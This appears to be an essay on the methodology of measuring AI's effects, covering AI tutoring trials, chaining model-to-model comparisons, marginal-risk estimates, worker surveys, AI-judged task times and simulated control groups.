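Three large trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026, and their control groups had access to different things. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested the use of Google's Gemini in half of pupils' maths lessons for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low spent two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in maths practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would have a tutor based on GPT-4o on their course websites. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who ran the fractions experiments.)

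| Trial | What controls did | AI that controls could use | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Ordinary maths lessons | None in maths lessons | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial maths, often with practice software | No conversational AI in the sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary university courses | Probably any public chatbot | −0.29 (−0.37 in sections of the same course) |

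The Sierra Leone trial came closest to having an untreated group. Each school had a monitor, and the monitors recorded only two incidents. Each time, a control pupil sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. The monitors couldn't see what pupils did at home. The Gemini classes also shared tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a structured lesson plan, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package compared with ordinary teaching. The confidence interval for that effect is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

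Google and Fab AI also report a gain of 0.38 for pupils who completed the intended 12 hours. This is close to 0.26 divided by 69%, the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, so it is too high if pupils who did eight or ten hours also benefited.

In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used maths software in at least some control sessions, so the trial mainly compared one kind of practice with others. The AI group also made little use of Khanmigo, and the median pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what Khanmigo adds. It would have been much more informative with a third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

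Using the tutor is unlikely to explain the Maryland result. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If using it caused the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations, each user would have lost 1.9 on average, which isn't plausible when so many opened it only once. Access could have affected students in other ways, for example if having an official tutor made them feel free to rely on ChatGPT. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading are at least as likely an explanation.

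*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared each class with its historical results, which removes steady differences between classes. It measured learning mostly with supervised written exams and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). The control students probably used chatbots too. If so, the gain is over what students achieve with the AI they already have.

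### Multiplying successive comparisons

If every trial compares a new model with the last one, researchers can try to reconstruct AI's total effect by multiplying the results. Suppose model A raises analysts' output by a factor of 1.3 compared with no AI, model B raises it by 1.2 compared with A, and model C by 1.25 compared with B. (These figures are also invented.)

(A / no AI) × (B / A) × (C / B) = C / no AI

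1.3 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.95

Model C therefore seems to almost double output, although no trial compared it with working unaided. The uncertainty grows with each link. If the logarithm of each factor has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the logarithm of the product has a standard error of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17. The 95% interval for the product runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. Errors that the trials share are worse because they don't partly cancel. If every trial underestimates its factor by 5%, the product is 14% too low.

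The multiplication works only if A and B cancel, which requires each model to perform equally well in both trials that include it. It may not if the trials use different tasks. Suppose writing a report and checking a spreadsheet each take an hour without AI. Model A halves the time for writing, and model B keeps that gain and also halves the time for checking. If the first trial tests only writing and the second only checking, the measured factor is 2 in each, and the product is 4. But with model B the two jobs together take one hour instead of two, so the true factor is 2.

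Changes in skill between trials cause errors too. Suppose beginners take 60 minutes without AI and 50 with model A, a factor of 1.2. After two years of practice, they take 40 minutes with model A and 32 with model B, a factor of 1.25. The product is 1.5, but the total improvement is 60 / 32, or about 1.9, because neither trial measures the drop from 50 minutes to 40 with model A. The trials also need similar participants. If the last trial recruits only enthusiasts who gain more than most people from new models, its factor will be too large for everyone else.

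Researchers can check a chain by including an old model in a later trial. A direct comparison of A and C should give a result close to 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. This check requires the same tasks and continued access to model A. The need for access is one reason the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to keep fixed versions available for research.

Small losses can add up across successive non-inferiority trials. If the consultancy replaces its assistant three times, and each new one is 2 points worse than the last, every replacement stays within the margin, but together they eliminate the original 6-point benefit.

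### Added risk over existing tools

Withholding a dangerous new model doesn't take away the models that attackers already have. In a hypothetical example, a group of novices has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with a search engine, an 8% chance with the best existing model and a 10% chance with a new one. Releasing the new model adds 2 percentage points to their chance of success. A regulator who attributed the full 8-point increase over the search engine to the new model might impose restrictions that hinder legitimate researchers while preventing only a quarter of that added risk.

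The boiling-frog objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide risk when several developers release similar models. Suppose two companies each release a model that raises the chance of harm from 2% to 8%, and having both models available is no worse than having one. Neither model then adds any risk compared with the other. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would change nothing, although withdrawing both would lower the risk by 6 percentage points.

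Developers' safety frameworks combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* measures biological risk against a fixed 2021 baseline, but it also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small in that situation. OpenAI's requirement about overall risk would be weaker if each change were measured from the level of risk at the time, because that would bring back the boiling-frog problem.

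Estimates of added risk also depend on which existing tool the control group gets. An attacker's realistic alternative may be an open model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. If the control group has only a commercial chatbot that refuses dangerous questions, it will do worse than that attacker would, and the new model will seem to add more risk than it does.

A developer that wants to show that its model adds little risk should follow the logic of a non-inferiority trial, setting the largest acceptable increase in the success rate beforehand and showing that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. Active Site's laboratory trial found none, but its results were compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate. If 10% of each group would succeed, ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points takes about 570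 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this, and ruling out 2 points takes about 3,500. At Active Site's cost of $12,000 per participant, even the smaller trial would cost nearly $14 million.

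## Asking or simulating what would have happened without AI

Few organisations can afford trials on that scale, and asking people how they would have done without AI is much cheaper. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues could check the answers against measurements. After the study, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If they judged the 119 minutes correctly, they imagined that the same task would have taken 119 / 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts predicted 38%, although the researchers paid them up to $50 for accuracy.

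Subtracting 40 points from every other survey's result would be a mistake, though. The trial had only 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### How the wording changes the answer

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about AI's effect in four ways. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. The other three questions were about value: how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The medians for these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

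METR designed the months and fraction questions to give equivalent answers. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI would have produced about half of it in one month. But the answers differed noticeably, so wording alone can change the result.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Suppose half of them reported that AI had at least doubled the value of their work. If nothing is known about the other 98%, the share among everyone emailed could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. METR also recruited through its own contacts, who responded far more often, but they may not resemble technical workers in general.

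The answer options in a survey can also affect the results. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing research papers, asked participants how much time they expected to save but offered only positive answers. When another question let them compare the tool with their usual methods, 17.5% found it about as efficient and 11.1% less efficient.

Scientists report saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The 637 scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking AI's output. If the seven hours don't already exclude this checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it saves only about five. Even a real saving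 may not lead to more findings, since 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

METR gave each response points for warning signs, such as reporting that AI helped on one question and hurt on another. It discarded the 10 worst of 359 responses. Among the rest, answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

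These checks catch careless respondents but not mistaken ones. Someone who overestimates how long unaided work takes will inflate every answer, so the answers will agree with each other. The developers in the early-2025 trial were also consistent, forecasting a 24% saving and later reporting 20%.

Respondents to the 2026 survey recalled a median gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025. METR points out that this roughly matches what the developers in its trial believed around that time. But those developers were wrong about their speed, so the match is poor evidence that the 1.3 figure is right.

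Evidence from outside the survey is more useful. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If they did lower their answers because of the trial, those answers can't independently confirm its result.

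Surveys are better at tracking change, as long as researchers ask similar people the same question each time and the errors stay about the same size. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025) found that technology workers expected only modest falls in productivity if they lost access to language models. The survey covered 1,963 people and was intended as a baseline for later ones. METR wants to survey its own participants again, which would also show whether they report the gain of 2.5 times that they forecast for March 2027.

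Figures from Anthropic's staff are harder to compare over time. Anthropic says its staff reported a 50% productivity boost in one survey. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The models had improved, but the questions were also different. Brinsa writes that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treated the polls as very loose evidence.

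Asking people to remember an earlier year keeps the question wording the same but adds memory errors. For example, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees what share of their work had involved AI 12 months before.

### What people would give up to keep AI

The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month.

METR rightly considers this weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations. Respondents didn't have to pay what they offered, and some offered more than their whole estimated salary. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their extra work, so someone whose output doubles may lose little by giving up AI if their pay stays the same. Someone who gains no speed may still pay a lot to avoid tedious work.

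METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Economists have a standard way to do this. Each participant names the lowest payment they would accept, and the researchers draw a random offer. If the offer is at least that amount, the participant gets the money and gives up AI for the month. Otherwise, they keep using AI and receive no payment.

This gives participants a reason to state their true minimum. Suppose it is $2,000. If they ask for $3,000 and the offer is $2,500, they miss a deal they would have liked. If they ask for $1,000 and the offer is $1,500, they give up AI for less than it is worth to them.

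The random offers would also create a real control group. Among people who named the same minimum, who loses AI would be random, so researchers could compare the work of those who lost it with the work of those who kept it. The study would still miss people who refuse any sum researchers could afford, and participants might postpone work until they got AI back. METR also suggests asking employers for their price, and asking workers about other tools. If workers demanded just as much to give up their calendar software, their price for AI would be weak evidence of its value.

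### Estimating how long a task would have taken

Researchers can also ask an AI model about one task at a time. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task had taken with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. The estimates without AI averaged about 90 minutes. The 80% time saving in Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the whole economy comes from this paper.

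Anthropic first reworded the instructions, which made little difference to the estimates (the correlations were 0.89 to 0.93), but this is only another test of consistency. Anthropic then had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks whose real times were on record. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and it tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

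Even a perfect correlation between estimated and actual times wouldn't show that the estimated savings are accurate, because a judge who always doubles the actual time would also produce one. If a task takes 18 minutes with AI and would take 45 without it, the saving is 60%. That judge would estimate 90 minutes without AI, making the saving appear to be 80%.

METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that their tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR checked them against, so an estimated speed-up of 4 times could be anything from 1.3 to 12. The judge usually gave longer times than the humans did, partly because it counted a task as successful if the user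 left without complaining. The human figures were estimates too, so the comparison doesn't show how close either was to the truth.

Estimates like these are more useful for trends than for absolute amounts. Epoch AI gave three AI models the same instructions for estimating how long each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex program would have taken without AI. The models agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but on the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output worth more than 24 hours of unaided work rose from 2% in spring 2025 to 8% a year later. A model that always overestimates would distort both percentages but not necessarily the direction of change. However, if AI has started to write longer code for the same job, the models may count the extra length as extra work.

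Time estimates can also hide a drop in quality. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts using AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the checking and finishes in six. A judge who compares only times will credit the second analyst with the larger saving. OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo points out that GPT-5's speed-up is only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

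A randomised trial can test such estimates only on average, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Lijo calculates that METR's early-2025 data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### Judges who have forgotten unaided work

Experts can misjudge how well people will do without AI, even on tasks the experts designed. When Active Site planned its laboratory trial, it assumed that about 19% of controls would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did.

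Estimating how long a task would take without AI will probably get harder as fewer people work without it. If someone asks the analyst in the earlier example how long a client summary takes "without AI", she may remember how fast she used to be (60 minutes) or imagine an afternoon without her assistant (75 minutes). Her answer would imply that the new model saves her 33% or 47% of the time, depending on which comparison she makes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a researcher on METR's trial who raised the same difficulty about developers with long experience of AI.

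Workers who trained with AI will have no memory of doing the work without it. AI judges may have a similar problem, since they learn how long tasks take largely from what people have written, and new text will increasingly describe work done with AI. No study appears to have measured either effect.

Researchers could protect against both by having people do a random sample of tasks without AI each year. If these tasks took 60% as long as the judge estimated, the researchers could reduce its other estimates by 40%. They would still need a few people willing to work without AI.

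### Simulated patients

Medical researchers have considered using simulated patients to fill a control group. *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs* (Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two completed stroke trials. The researchers pretended that recruitment of controls had stopped early, trained an AI model on the controls recruited by then, and used it to generate the rest.

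In the larger trial, treatment had reduced the share of patients who died or became dependent by 1.2 percentage points. With only the first 10% of the real controls, the simulation showed an increase of 0.4 points instead. With the first half of them, it showed a reduction of 2.1 points. In some cases the simulated effect was about twice the original.

These errors are less serious than they sound, because the original effect was tiny and had a standard error of 1.4 points. The false certainty is more worrying. When Fernandes and colleagues trained the models on randomly chosen controls, up to 64% of the resulting trials found a statistically significant effect, although neither original trial had. One reason is that the original trials were close to the significance threshold, so small changes could push a result past it.

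Generating more controls doesn't make the estimated average more accurate. Suppose the consultancy again has 25 real controls, whose average score has a standard error of 2 points. It trains an AI model on them, generates 375 more, and treats all 400 as real, so the standard error appears to fall to 0.5 points. But if the 25 real controls happened to average 3 points below the true average, the generated ones will be about 3 points too low as well. The true standard error is still about 2 points, and the consultancy's supposed 95% confidence interval contains the true average only a little over a third of the time.

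If the 25 real controls have used AI for years, a model based only on their data will generate more people who have used AI for years, and it can't show how they would have scored without it. A simulation can add information only if it draws on other data, such as old records, and then it has the same problems with drift as any historical control.

### Language models as participants

A researcher could instead ask a language model to simulate an analyst who has no AI. The model would have to make the mistakes people make, and about as often. It might have learned these patterns from published studies, but not from observing the consultancy's analysts. Simulating more analysts would not solve this problem, because every simulation would rely on the same assumptions.

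Language models can still help researchers prepare a study. Lijo used one to test a theory about how carefully people check AI's work. The model reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and accepted a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The theory correctly predicted less checking, but it also predicted a gradual change, whereas the model switched abruptly between checking and not checking. Lijo warns that this is no direct evidence about people. A pilot like this can reveal unclear instructions or a broken scoring system before a researcher pays human participants, but it can't supply the control group's average.

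### Forecasts as an aid to a real trial

Estimates of unaided performance are safest in a trial that also has real controls. In METR's early-2025 trial, adjusting for the developers' forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%. The forecasts didn't have to be accurate, because randomisation makes the forecasts and their errors similar in both groups on average.

If a forecast has a correlation of r with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the number of observations a trial needs to about 1 − r² times the original number. Developers' forecasts on Anthropic's software tasks had a correlation of 0.67, so a trial that adjusted for them would need 55% as many tasks. With Claude's forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.46, it would need 79% as many.

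Before randomisation, researchers must record how long developers expect each task to take without AI. A developer who has just struggled with an AI tool may decide that the task was hard and raise their estimate of how long it would have taken unaided. Adjusting for that estimate would remove part of the slowdown the trial was meant to measure.
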